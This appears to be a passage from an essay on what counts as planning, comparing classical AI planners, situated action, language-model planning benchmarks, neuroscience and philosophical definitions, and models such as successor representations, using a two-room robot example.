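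Agre and Chapman had also built Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one situation the penguin has to kick a cube against another cube, so that it stops in line with a bee, and then kick it again. A classical planner would write a four-step plan, but Pengi has no plan. It recognises arrangements on the screen that suggest a useful move, makes the move and looks again. Pengi makes the last kick because the cube is now in line with the bee, whereas a program following the plan would make it because it had reached step four.

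Pengi therefore has aims, and Agre and Chapman say that its kind of improvisation involves ideas about what might happen. They don't call it planning, because they think the word should at least imply a plan. In a later summary, Chapman says that activity doesn't require plans or planning and doesn't necessarily benefit from them.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a similar view by studying people. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) opens by contrasting two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course and works to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets out for an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any time but cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, even when it follows a plan. She compared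 a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also see the terrain itself.

Bratman's plans are also incomplete, but he disagrees with Agre and Chapman about how strongly a plan has to guide action. For Bratman, a plan rules out options that conflict with it, while Agre and Chapman give it no more authority than a reminder.

Planning researchers had two replies. One was replanning, which Shakey's designers had found necessary from the start because the robot often ended up in a state the planner had not expected. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) describe their execution monitor, which computed the facts that the remaining steps depended on at each point in the plan. After every action, it checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the robot could go straight to the last step, then to the one before, and so on. The planner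 started again only if every check failed. If someone unlocks the study while the robot is picking up the key, the monitor skips the unlocking. If the robot drops the key, the monitor has it pick the key up again.

Agre and Chapman knew of such systems and compared them to waiting for your car to hit something before changing direction. The comparison is unfair to Shakey's monitor, which could also take advantage of good luck, though only when it involved a fact already in the plan. It would not have detected an open window into the study if the plan didn't mention one. Ghallab and colleagues later accepted much of the criticism. Their example is a traveller from Trento to Canberra who leaves lunch and the last bus undecided, drops some steps on the way and revises the rest when a delay makes her miss a connection. They argue that a system should almost never carry out a finished plan without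 monitoring and changing it.

The other reply was to compute a policy instead of a sequence. When actions have uncertain results, planners often use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state. Its solution is a policy that prescribes an action for every state, so an unexpected result needs no new plan. But a policy that covers every state may be too large to write down. The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg raised this objection to "universal plans", which also cover every situation, and extended it to Pengi.

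The reply that a policy counts as a plan also weakens the word "plan", since even Pengi has a policy. Planners must therefore differ from other controllers in how they got their policies. A program that computes its policy from a model of its actions has planned, but Pengi has not, because Agre and Chapman wired its responses by hand.

The critics were right that plans rarely determine behaviour completely. A person who deviates from directions to get around a fence is still using them, so a definition of planning should require only that a plan can influence what the system does.

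### Can language models plan?

Since 2022 the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues have argued that large language models cannot plan. They built PlanBench, a set of classical planning problems in English, and used a program to check whether each answer was a solution. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' plans often looked plausible but failed the check, especially when Kambhampati's group disguised the names of objects and actions. The group proposed that language models should suggest plans and a separate, reliable program should verify them.

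The best-known disguised test is Mystery Blocksworld. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that it keeps the rules of a block-stacking world but renames the objects and relations, which removes any help from familiar words. In the key-and-door problem, "take the key" might become "glorp the fennel". A STRIPS planner would solve the new version just as easily, because only the three lists matter. Kambhampati is therefore applying the classical definition strictly when he demands correct plans in renamed worlds. A system that solves the original problem but fails the renamed one must have relied on what it had read about keys and doors.

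That would show a lack of general ability, but not necessarily a failure to plan in familiar surroundings. Bratman's traveller relies on what he knows about cabs and buses, and he would probably do badly if someone replaced every word in his timetable with nonsense.

Newer models largely pass the strict test anyway. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in PDDL, a standard planning language that gives each action's conditions and effects. The problems covered eight domains from an international planning competition. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Three classical planners, including two winners of the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per problem. A renamed version of the problems replaced all the names with random strings. A 2026 revision of the paper added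 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Solver | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These problems are much harder than PlanBench's. Their block problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench, and one of GPT-5's plans for an elevator problem had 1,729 steps. The classical planners still did clearly better in some domains, such as directing planetary rovers, and used far less computing power.

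One possible explanation is that Gemini recognised old problems under their new names. Its written reasoning shows that it identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But its total fell by seven both in those four domains, from 104 to 97, and in the four it never identified, from 141 to 134. When a model doesn't recognise a domain and the names are random, it has little to use except the stated conditions and effects. These results are therefore good evidence that Gemini can choose actions from a description of what they do, which is close to what Geffner means by planning.

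Classical planners never return an invalid plan, and many would solve any solvable problem given enough time. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model offers neither guarantee. People don't either, so defining planning by these guarantees would exclude the clearest cases of it.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four language models 50 problems in English and found that they did worse when they also had to act. The best arrangement solved 78% of the solvable problems when the models wrote out a complete plan, but only 40% when they acted step by step in a simulator, where one impossible action ended the attempt. Acting was not inherently harder, because an agent with enough steps could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out. The agents changed the simulated world far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from attempting an impossible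 action. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is much weaker than those at the top of the table, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current systems. They show that producing a correct plan and acting well are separate achievements, as Agre and Chapman maintained.

### One ability or two?

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning involves at least two abilities, whereas the debate so far treats it as something that a model has more or less of. The paper tests 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning problems, with 130 questions of each of eight kinds. The models answered directly and after written reasoning, and most also answered while keeping notes in files.

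The analysis comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate pupils' abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, each *b* is the question's difficulty for that ability, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one and a 10% chance on the other answers correctly only 9% of the time. This version scored 20,978 on a standard measure that combines fit with a penalty for complexity, where lower is better. A version with a single ability scored 21,245, and one with two abilities that could make up for each other scored 23,033.

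Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities, operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers questions such as whether the robot can unlock the door now, and what will be true after it does. Structural enumeration covers questions about the whole range of possible states, such as whether the robot could ever be in the study with the door still locked, or which facts (like "key in hand") must become true in every solution.

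Operational reasoning improved by 4.34 points for each unit of the logarithm of model size, while structural enumeration improved by only 0.07. Written reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 points and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. Qwen3.5-27B was also much better at using an enumeration than at making one. On questions about which facts are reachable, it scored 56.9% with written reasoning and 70.0% when the researchers gave it a complete, verified list of reachable facts. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly.

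Huang and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and no leading commercial ones, so larger systems may not show the same weakness. Most of the questions are also about a planning problem and do not ask for a plan. A robot can find its way into the study without listing every state it could reach. To establish that no plan exists, it has to rule out every route to the goal, which requires something like structural enumeration. That may help explain why the agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts.

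## Which roles do the architecture-neutral accounts require?

An account of planning is architecture-neutral if it describes what a planner does without naming the parts that do it. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers have all proposed such accounts, often in a sentence or two of a work on another subject. Most of them describe much the same process, but small differences in wording determine whether hard cases, including the three controllers in the two rooms, count as planning.

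### Trying out actions before taking them

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. It could use this model to try out alternatives, conclude which was best and respond to future situations before they arose. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2026), a study of neurons in people, interprets Craik's model as one that keeps only the information that matters at the moment.

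A ranking of decision procedures from AI safety research puts the same idea at the fourth of six levels. At level one, a creature does what worked for its ancestors. At level two, it does what has worked in its own past, and at level three, what has worked for others like it in similar situations. At level four, it plans, which means it imagines various plans and does what worked in its imagination. At the last two levels, it improves its thinking. At level five, it learns from experience how many actions to consider and how long to spend on each, and at level six, it also learns this by imitation and by imagining how other ways of thinking would turn out.

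The table in the two rooms is roughly at level one, with a programmer in place of ancestors. The learner is at level two and the planner at level four. The important step is from level three, where a creature can consider whether anyone like it has been in this position and how things went, to level four, where it can consider what would happen if it did something nobody has ever tried.

*The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon* (Gulz, 1991) gives a more detailed definition. A planner represents its starting situation and a goal, and generates one or more sets of instructions to itself for reaching the goal from that situation. An instruction may name an action, such as turning left at the square, or only a subgoal, such as getting over the wall somehow. The planner must also accept or reject the instructions before it acts on any of them. It need not be conscious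 of its planning, be able to describe it, or carry out the plan.

In one of Gulz's examples, a woman wants something to eat with her tea. The nearby shop is closed and the supermarket would take too long, so she thinks of baking scones with nuts. She has nuts but no nutcracker. Then she remembers a friend who cracked walnuts with a garlic press, and decides to try that. She rejects some ideas and accepts others before she acts.

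Gulz distinguishes plans from routines and ready-made programs. A flatworm follows a routine when it turns until the current carrying the smell of food is equally strong on both sides of its head, and then creeps forward. A ready-made program is more flexible because it may contain different actions for open ground and confined spaces, but the creature has inherited or learned these actions and only has to activate them. A plan is a program that the planner has generated and tested for itself. Belief-desire-intention software would therefore not be planning when it retrieves a recipe written by a programmer, though it might plan how to reach a subgoal that the recipe leaves open.

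Having a goal isn't enough for planning either, because a planner must also test actions without performing them. Someone who reaches for a piece of fruit has a goal, but tests the action during the movement by comparing the position of the hand with the goal. Gulz makes this distinction partly in reply to the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who in 1960 defined a plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of a series of operations. By that definition, much routine behaviour follows a plan.

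Principia Cybernetica Web's *Planning* gives two definitions from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Arbib's definition and Krippendorff's both require the planner to generate different courses of action and choose among them before acting, which Gulz's does not. A person who thinks of a single route, checks that it will work and takes it has planned by Gulz's definition but not by the other two.

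### Acting now or preparing for later

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* defines planning by what goes in and what comes out. It is any computational process that takes a model and produces or improves a policy:

model → planning → policy

This definition doesn't mention the present moment, so it includes background planning, such as the learner's rehearsal of a turn it remembers.

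*Computational elements of natural vision* defines planning as taking future situations, observations or rewards into account when selecting the current action. The alternative is a greedy policy, which takes whatever looks best at each moment and usually does badly when a task has several steps. Suppose the robot immediately lost 1 point for turning left at S and gained 1 point for turning right. A greedy robot would turn right and finish with at most 1 + 5 = 6 points, while a robot that took the exits into account would turn left and finish with −1 + 8 = 7.

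Some neuroscientists, by contrast, count preparation for later decisions as planning. *The Neuroscience of Planning*, a short summary on the medical news site Omnicuris, reports that a 2026 review by Mattar and colleagues treats planning in the brain as a family of learning processes. Animals at rest replay possible journeys in the hippocampus, and this replay may train other circuits long before a decision arises. On this view, searching forward from the present is a special case of planning.

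In an earlier neuroscientific definition, Mattar and Lengyel (2022) describe planning as the process of selecting an action or a sequence of actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes". Taken literally, this includes the learner, whose stored 8 for left summarizes how desirable the outcomes of turning left have been. Neuroscientists generally want to exclude this case, and often do so by mentioning a model. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) describes planning mechanisms as ones that use predictive models of the environment to evaluate and select actions. It contrasts them with learning from past rewards, and with an even simpler habit of repeating whatever the animal last did in the same situation.

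### Recognising a planner without knowing its parts

Some writers need a definition of planning that covers systems whose workings nobody understands yet. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which discusses future AI systems, defines "agentic planning" as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Its standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it.

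Carlsmith divides planning into two parts. A person who plans (a) uses a model of how actions cause outcomes to (b) select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. He accepts that people may not literally do this, as long as what they do is close enough, at some level of abstraction, for others to predict their behaviour by assuming that they do. He applies the same standard to machines. A machine needs no explicit formula for its objectives, and it does not have to maximise anything or plan on every occasion, since planning a single action is enough.

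He counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, as an agentic planner. He does not count thermostats, forest fires or balls rolling down hills. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, qualifies, because its long and flexible strategies do not show whether it represents their consequences. He also excludes a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it does so to promote its own objectives.

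*P₂B*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo, has a similar structure. It defines planning as using a world model to predict the consequences of various actions and taking those with good predicted consequences. The definition explicitly includes carrying out the plan. It also includes anything "relevantly similar", such as a collection of rules of thumb for when to calculate, as long as the results are much the same.

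*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* requires a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The researchers looked for separate evidence of each in a puzzle-playing network.

### Proposals without predictions

Another analysis from AI safety research doesn't require prediction at all. It concerns "deliberation", a broader notion than planning, and its author intended it to cover animals, natural selection and bureaucracies as well as programs. It has three steps, each with a type signature, which is a notation for what a step takes in and what it gives out:

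- Propose: *S* → Δ{*X*}. From the system's state *S*, this step produces a collection of proposals *X*, with at least one in it. The Δ means that chance may affect which proposals appear.
- Promote: *S* → {*X*} → {*V*}. Given the state and the proposals, this step assigns each proposal a weight *V*, which is often a number.
- Act: {*X* × *V*} → *A*. This step turns the weighted proposals into activity *A*.

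Promote may score each proposal separately, which makes it an evaluation, *S* → *X* → *V*, or it may sort the whole collection by comparing proposals with one another. Act often selects one proposal and carries it out, but it can also just shift the balance among several.

At point S in the two rooms, the planner's proposals are left and right, their weights are 8 and 5, and the activity is a left turn. The same is true of the learner, except that it looks up the 8 and the 5 instead of working them out. Promote requires some criterion for weighing proposals, but not a forecast of what they would lead to. The table has only one proposal, "go left", so there is nothing to weigh. The analysis calls this kind of process a reaction.

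This analysis therefore puts the learner in the same class as the planner, while Carlsmith's definition puts it with the table. They classify it differently only because Carlsmith's definition requires prediction and this analysis doesn't. The analysis does suggest that good deliberators will tend to model the parts of their surroundings that matter to their goals, but it counts a model as an aid to deliberation rather than a requirement for it.

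### Five roles

These accounts require some or all of five roles. The list summarizes the accounts, and no single author gives it in this form.

- An aim is a standard by which some outcomes are better than others. If the standard changed, the system would favour different outcomes.
- Options are representations of things that the system could do and has not yet done. An option can be a single act, a sequence or a policy, and the system must be able to turn it down.
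- Prediction produces information about what would follow if the system took an option. It has to depend on both the option and the circumstances, so that a relevant change in either can change the forecast.
- Evaluation applies the aim to the predicted outcome and gives a verdict on the option. The verdict can be a score, a place in a ranking or a simple yes or no.
- Guidance of action is the effect of the verdict on what the system does. With a different verdict and everything else equal, the system would be disposed to act differently.

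Like the states in Lewis's definition of pain, these roles depend on one another. A box that contains a thermostat and a weather-forecasting program has a set temperature and makes predictions, but it doesn't plan, because the thermostat never uses the forecasts.

A formula for the simplest kind of planner shows how the roles fit together:

*o*\* = the option *o* in *O* for which *U*(*P*(*s*, *o*)) is highest

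*O* is the set of options and *s* is the present situation. *P* predicts the outcome of taking option *o* in that situation, and *U* is the aim, written as a rule for scoring outcomes. Evaluation means calculating *U*(*P*(*s*, *o*)), and guidance means doing *o*\*. In the two rooms, *O* contains four routes, one for each exit. *P* predicts 0, 8, 5 and 4 points for them, *U* counts the points, and *o*\* is the route through room A to the second exit. The five roles are less demanding than the formula, because Gulz's planner could accept the first set of instructions that seems good enough and never look for the highest score.

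| Account | Aim | Options | Prediction | Evaluation | Guidance of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craik | Implied | Several alternatives | From a small-scale model | Concluding which is best | A better response to what comes |
| Gulz | A represented goal | One or several sets of instructions | Consequences of possible actions | Assent or dissent | Possible but not necessary |
| Sutton and Barto | Implied by "improves" | Implied | From a model | Implied by "improves" | Through a policy, perhaps later |
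| Mattar and Lengyel | What counts as desirable | Actions or sequences | Implied by "outcomes" | By desirability | Selection of an action |
| Carlsmith | Objectives | Actions, outputs or policies | From a causal model, or close enough | Rating by criteria | Necessary |
| *P₂B* | A goal | Various courses of action | From a world model, or something similar | Good or bad consequences | Necessary |
| Level four of six | Implied | Various imagined plans | From a world model | Best imagined consequences | Picking an action |
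| Propose, Promote, Act | Some criterion | At least one, or two to avoid being a reaction | Not necessary | Weighting | Necessary |
| *Interpreting Emergent Planning* | Implied | Sequences of future actions | By any means | By predicted consequences | Necessary |

Every account includes some form of evaluation and needs an aim, though in several the reader has to supply the aim. Most disagreements about which cases count as planning come from differences in the columns for options, prediction and guidance.

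### One part can play several roles

A system can fill the five roles with fewer than five components. The Propose, Promote, Act analysis explicitly allows a system to combine some of its steps, and engineers have divided the work in different ways. Programmers gave AlphaZero, which plays chess and other board games, both a model of the game and a procedure for searching through moves. MuZero uses a similar procedure but learns its model. Thinker learns the search as well. The network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning* has no separate component for the model or the search.

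Brains also appear to use the same parts for several roles. In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, one population of neurons in the upper parietal lobe, towards the back of the head, responded to physical properties of a scene, predicted whether objects would collide, and encoded the person's intended action. Some individual neurons did more than one of these things, so looking for a separate region for each role would have missed the overlap.

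It can be difficult to distinguish a fused role from a missing one. The learner's stored 8 for left records how turning left has worked out. It stays at 8 when the exit drops to 1 point, so it doesn't combine an evaluation with a prediction of what turning left would lead to now. Suppose instead that a neural network takes in a map of the rooms and the announced payoffs, and outputs 8 and 5 before the change and 1 and 5 after it. There is a much stronger case that this network fuses the two roles, even if nobody can find separate steps inside it.

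### Taking the roles away one at a time

Removing a role from the planner at S, while leaving the rest as intact as possible, also shows what that role contributes.

Without an aim, the robot still works through the four routes and foresees 0, 8, 5 and 4 points, but no result is better than any other, so it is only daydreaming. If it picks a route at random, it will average 4.25 points. A new aim would make it a planner again. If it aimed to finish with exactly 5 points, it would use the same four forecasts and go right. Real daydreams often retain some aim, which makes them hard to classify. Gulz describes a man at work who thinks about going to his summer house and begins to imagine a burglar coming out with the old wall clock. She calls this close to daydreaming, but includes it among her examples of planning because the man has a goal, to deal with the burglar with as little trouble as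 possible.

A robot without options can forecast that it is about to enter room A and receive 8 points, and it can rate that as a good result, but it has nothing to accept or refuse. Gulz would say that a single option is enough to restore planning, provided the robot could reject it. Arbib and Krippendorff would ask for at least two. The difference matters once the exit drops to 1 point. A robot that has considered only the left turn can tell that the turn is now a poor choice, but it must come up with another option before it can do better.

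Without prediction, the robot still has two turns to choose from and the goal of earning points, but it cannot tell which turn serves that goal. It needs ratings from another source, and if they come from past experience, the planner has become the learner. Prediction is the only role whose removal can leave a competent controller, since the learner collects the full 8 points as long as the payoffs stay the same. That explains why the accounts disagree more about prediction than about evaluation, and why psychologists have to change the payoffs to find out which kind of controller an animal has.

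Without evaluation, the robot has an aim and accurate forecasts but never checks the forecasts against the aim. If it takes the first route on its list, it will leave by the first exit of room A, even though it correctly predicted that doing so would bring no reward.

Finally, the engineer cuts the wire between the calculation and the wheels and has the robot steered by coin toss. The robot still works out correctly that left is best, but half the time it turns right. Carlsmith and *P₂B* would not call this planning, since both require the system to act on its conclusions. Krippendorff holds that planning always selects among a system's possible futures and therefore shows in its behaviour. Gulz, by contrast, treats planning as a separate phase that may lead to no action, and Sutton and Barto require only that planning produce a policy.

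Guidance is best understood as a disposition to affect what the planner does, which a plan can have even if no one ever carries it out. The couple who plan a holiday and then stay at home therefore count as planners, because their plan would have affected which train they took if they had gone. The robot with the cut wire doesn't count, because it does move and its calculation has no effect on where. This departs a little from Carlsmith, who requires plans to be executed, but it keeps his reason for excluding the business plan a language model writes on request, which is that the plan has no influence on what the model itself goes on to do.

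### Does a planner have to keep its plan?

The robot with the cut wire loses its plan's influence at once. A plan can also lose its influence gradually, if the system forgets it. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* (2026) gives the example of a driver who passes a sign for a roundabout and works out that she needs the fifth exit. By the time she reaches the roundabout, she can no longer see the sign, so she has to remember the plan. She then has to fit it to the roundabout, which may have an unusual shape. This suggests a sixth role, preserving a plan between making it and carrying it out.

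Whether the robot needs this role depends on where it can get its information. Suppose a notice at S lists the points for every exit. If the rooms have no notices, the robot has to remember "left, then the second exit", or it will have to guess in room A. If the same notice hangs in every room, the robot can forget everything on the way, work out the best exit again when it arrives, and still take the same route and score the same 8 points. A chess program that starts afresh after each move works like this, because the board contains everything it needs.

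None of the nine accounts lists preservation as a separate requirement. Gulz comes closest, by requiring that a planner can represent goals and actions without immediately acting on them, but those representations may last only a moment. Memory is therefore better seen as something guidance needs when there is a delay and the original information is gone. Gulz's cyclist needs it because she decides in the evening to freeze a block of ice to keep her salad cool on the next day's ride.

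A system can have all five roles without the stability of Bratman's traveller, who remembers his flight and also resists reconsidering it. The driver, for example, could preserve her plan perfectly and still drop it as soon as another exit looked slightly better.

### Are these definitions too broad to be useful?

Kumar and Kokotajlo's main claim in *P₂B* is that, for almost any final goal, a planner does well to bring about more or better planning towards that goal. Their examples range from acquiring resources and staying in existence to glancing up from a phone to see where the door is. They concede that a critic could call the claim true by definition, since they define "planner" and "better" so broadly. They answer that the breadth gives them a useful starting point for questions about agency, and that they don't consider it interesting in itself. One reader commented that such an idea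 should be judged by its applications, which the essay had not stated.

The Propose, Promote, Act analysis has the same problem in a more extreme form. Because it allows a single proposal, it applies even to a rock, which can be described as always proposing to behave as a rock does. Its author admits that the scheme feels somewhat vacuous, but says the useful part is the contrast between systems that weigh several proposals and those that merely react.

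The five roles exclude the rock, the flatworm, the thermostat, the table and the learner, so the definition isn't trivial. But Carlsmith and *P₂B* add the phrases "close enough" and "relevantly similar" to be fair to unfamiliar systems, and these phrases can let in too much. Kumar and Kokotajlo require a collection of rules of thumb to behave like a planner only in some relevant class of environments. If that class is small enough, almost anything will qualify. The table, for example, behaves exactly like the planner as long as the exits are worth 0, 8, 5 and 4.

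The remedy is to state which class of environments the claim covers. Suppose each of the four exits can pay any whole number of points from 0 to 9, giving 10,000 combinations, and someone announces the payoffs before each run. The instruction "go left" is a best choice in 5,665 of them, including ties, while the planner makes a best choice in all 10,000. The claim that the table is relevantly similar to a planner is therefore true for one set of payoffs and false for the whole range, and neither statement is trivial. Kumar and Kokotajlo warn in a footnote to *P₂B* that replacing calculation with rules of thumb tends to narrow the range of environments in which a system behaves like a planner.

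A loose enough description can also make almost any process seem to have these roles. A ball on a hillside has no representation of the directions it doesn't take, and a wall ten metres downhill doesn't affect how it starts to roll. Saying that it aims for low ground, has every direction as an option and evaluates each by its slope adds nothing to an ordinary account of gravity and slope. With the planner at S, changing a distant exit alters the first turn, which is hard to explain without mentioning a forecast.

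Carlsmith also warns against making the test too strict. All complex thinking consists of many simpler steps, and many of these, taken one by one, look like "if this, then that" rules. They resemble the reflex of pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which seems quite unlike planning a trip. Finding such rules inside a brain or a network doesn't show that it isn't planning, because that depends on whether the steps together play the required roles.

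## Must a planner predict consequences with a model of the world?

Most of the accounts require a planner to predict, but they give little detail on how good the predictions must be or what must produce them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to programs that predict the next state, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. It adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Having a model is therefore a matter of degree, and one way to measure it is to test which changes in the world a system can take into account before experiencing them.

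### From a simulator to a stored forecast

The planner in the two rooms has an explicit simulator, so it can plan a sequence of steps it has never taken. It also stores the layout and the payoffs separately, so an engineer can correct either one without changing the other.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which has a narrower model. MuZero turns an observation, such as an image of a Go board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. Given a hidden state and a possible move, a trained network computes the next hidden state. At each step, MuZero predicts only three things: the immediate reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (which moves look promising). Training doesn't require a hidden state to match the real board, so MuZero can learn whatever internal rules make its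 planning most accurate.

In the two rooms, a model like this could predict that turning left brings 0 points now and 8 later, without representing the walls of room A or even that it is a room. The model wouldn't help if the robot's task changed to finding a room with blue walls. It still plays the prediction role, because its forecasts depend on both the move and the situation. A planner has to predict what matters to its aim, but not necessarily what it will see.

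The successor representation, which goes back to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, stores forecasts instead of computing them. For each place *s*, it records how often the agent can expect to visit every other place *s*′ if it starts from *s* and keeps to its present policy. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula for these expected visits, and the value of a place then follows from a simple sum:

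*M*(*s*, *s*′) = expected visits to *s*′ after starting from *s*, with later visits counting for less

*V*(*s*) = sum over all *s*′ of *M*(*s*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′)

*R*(*s*′) is the reward at *s*′. *Reward Bases* writes the whole table of visits as *M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …, where *T* holds the probabilities of each single step under the current policy. *I* counts the agent's current place, *T*² gives the probabilities for two steps, and γ is the discount on later visits. The runs in the two rooms are so short that γ can be 1.

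To choose at S, the robot needs one row of expected visits for each turn. Suppose it has formed the habit of taking the better exit in each room:

| Turn | Exit A1 (0 points) | Exit A2 (8 points) | Exit B1 (5 points) | Exit B2 (4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying visits by points gives 8 for left and 5 for right. If exit A2 drops to 1 point, the robot multiplies again, gets 1 and 5, and turns right without first going left.

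The robot does not adjust correctly to other news. If exit B2 rises to 10 points, the robot still values the right turn at 5, because its row for that turn contains no visits to B2. If someone locks exit A2, the row for the left turn still contains a visit to A2. The next table gives the robot's first choice after each announcement and the points it collects.

| Announcement at S | Simulator | Successor representation | Learner |
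|---|---|---|---|
| A2 drops to 1 | Right, 5 points | Right, 5 points | Left, 1 point |
| B2 rises to 10 | Right, 10 points | Left, 8 points | Left, 8 points |
| A2 is locked | Right, 5 points | Left, 0 points | Left, 0 points |

The stored visits also depend on how the robot behaved when it learned them. A robot that had wandered at random would have ½ in the columns for both exits of each room. It would value left at ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4 and right at ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5, so it would turn right even before anything changed.

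*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out that an agent can learn a successor representation by model-free methods and still revalue places almost as fast as a model-based agent when rewards change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that can distinguish the two kinds of agent. Participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence followed by a reward. The experimenters then swap either the rewards or the third stimuli, show participants only the last two stimuli of each sequence, and ask them to choose between the two starting stimuli. Researchers have traditionally taken success after either swap as a sign of model-based learning, but an agent relying only on a successor representation would succeed only when the rewards were swapped.

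The successor representation stores where a turn leads separately from what the destination is worth, while the learner combines both in a single value, 8. A robot that uses the successor representation can fairly be said to plan when the value of its usual exit changes, but not when a door is locked.

### Rehearsing old experience

An agent can also store what it observed, what it did and the rewards it received, and later train on these records again, which is called experience replay. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides compare replay with a parametric model, a function whose adjustable numbers the agent fits to its experience to predict what actions do. They argue that both allow planning, which they define as using more computation, but no new experience, to improve predictions and decisions. Earlier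 researchers had shown that an agent planning with a parametric model could learn Atari video games from little data, and had compared it mainly with an agent that used replay. Van Hasselt and his colleagues then got better results with replay than anyone had with a parametric model.

The learner's rehearsal of a remembered turn is replay of this kind. When exit A2 drops to 1 point, someone first has to correct the record of how many points it gave, because rehearsing the old record would only confirm the old value of 8. Three rehearsals then replace the three real runs the learner would otherwise need.

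The records cover only what the robot has already done. If it had never turned right, it would have no record of room B to rehearse, whereas a parametric model would still produce a forecast, possibly a bad one. Where the robot does have experience, a record of what happened last time can serve as a prediction of what would happen next time, but only if the robot uses it that way rather than merely storing it.

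### Assuming success and working backwards

Planning as inference looks less like prediction because it starts from the result. As *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons* explains, the planner represents future states, actions and rewards in one joint probability distribution. It then assumes it will obtain a high total reward and uses Bayes's rule to infer which policy makes that assumption most plausible.

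*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* gives a version in which all available actions are equally likely to begin with, and the probability of "success" rises exponentially with the reward along a path:

*P*(path | success) ∝ *P*(path) × *e*^(total reward)

The four routes through the two rooms each start at 25%. Their weights are *e*⁰ = 1, *e*⁸ ≈ 2,981, *e*⁵ ≈ 148 and *e*⁴ ≈ 55. The two routes that begin with a left turn have 94% of the total weight, so the robot goes left. When exit A2 drops to 1 point, its weight falls to about 2.7, and the routes through room B have 98% of the total.

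This method still depends on a model. *P*(path) is the probability that one place will follow another, and without it the planner could not tell which actions lead to success. Inference changes how the planner evaluates and selects, sometimes for the worse. An exit that gave 0 or 10 points with equal probability would average 5 points, but its weight would be about 11,000, far more than the weight of an exit that always gave 8.

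### Does competence require a model?

A system might also have a model that nobody built into it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from systems that simply keep sensing and acting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) replied in *General agents contain world models* with a proof that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

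The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal along with the history so far. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal must be met now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

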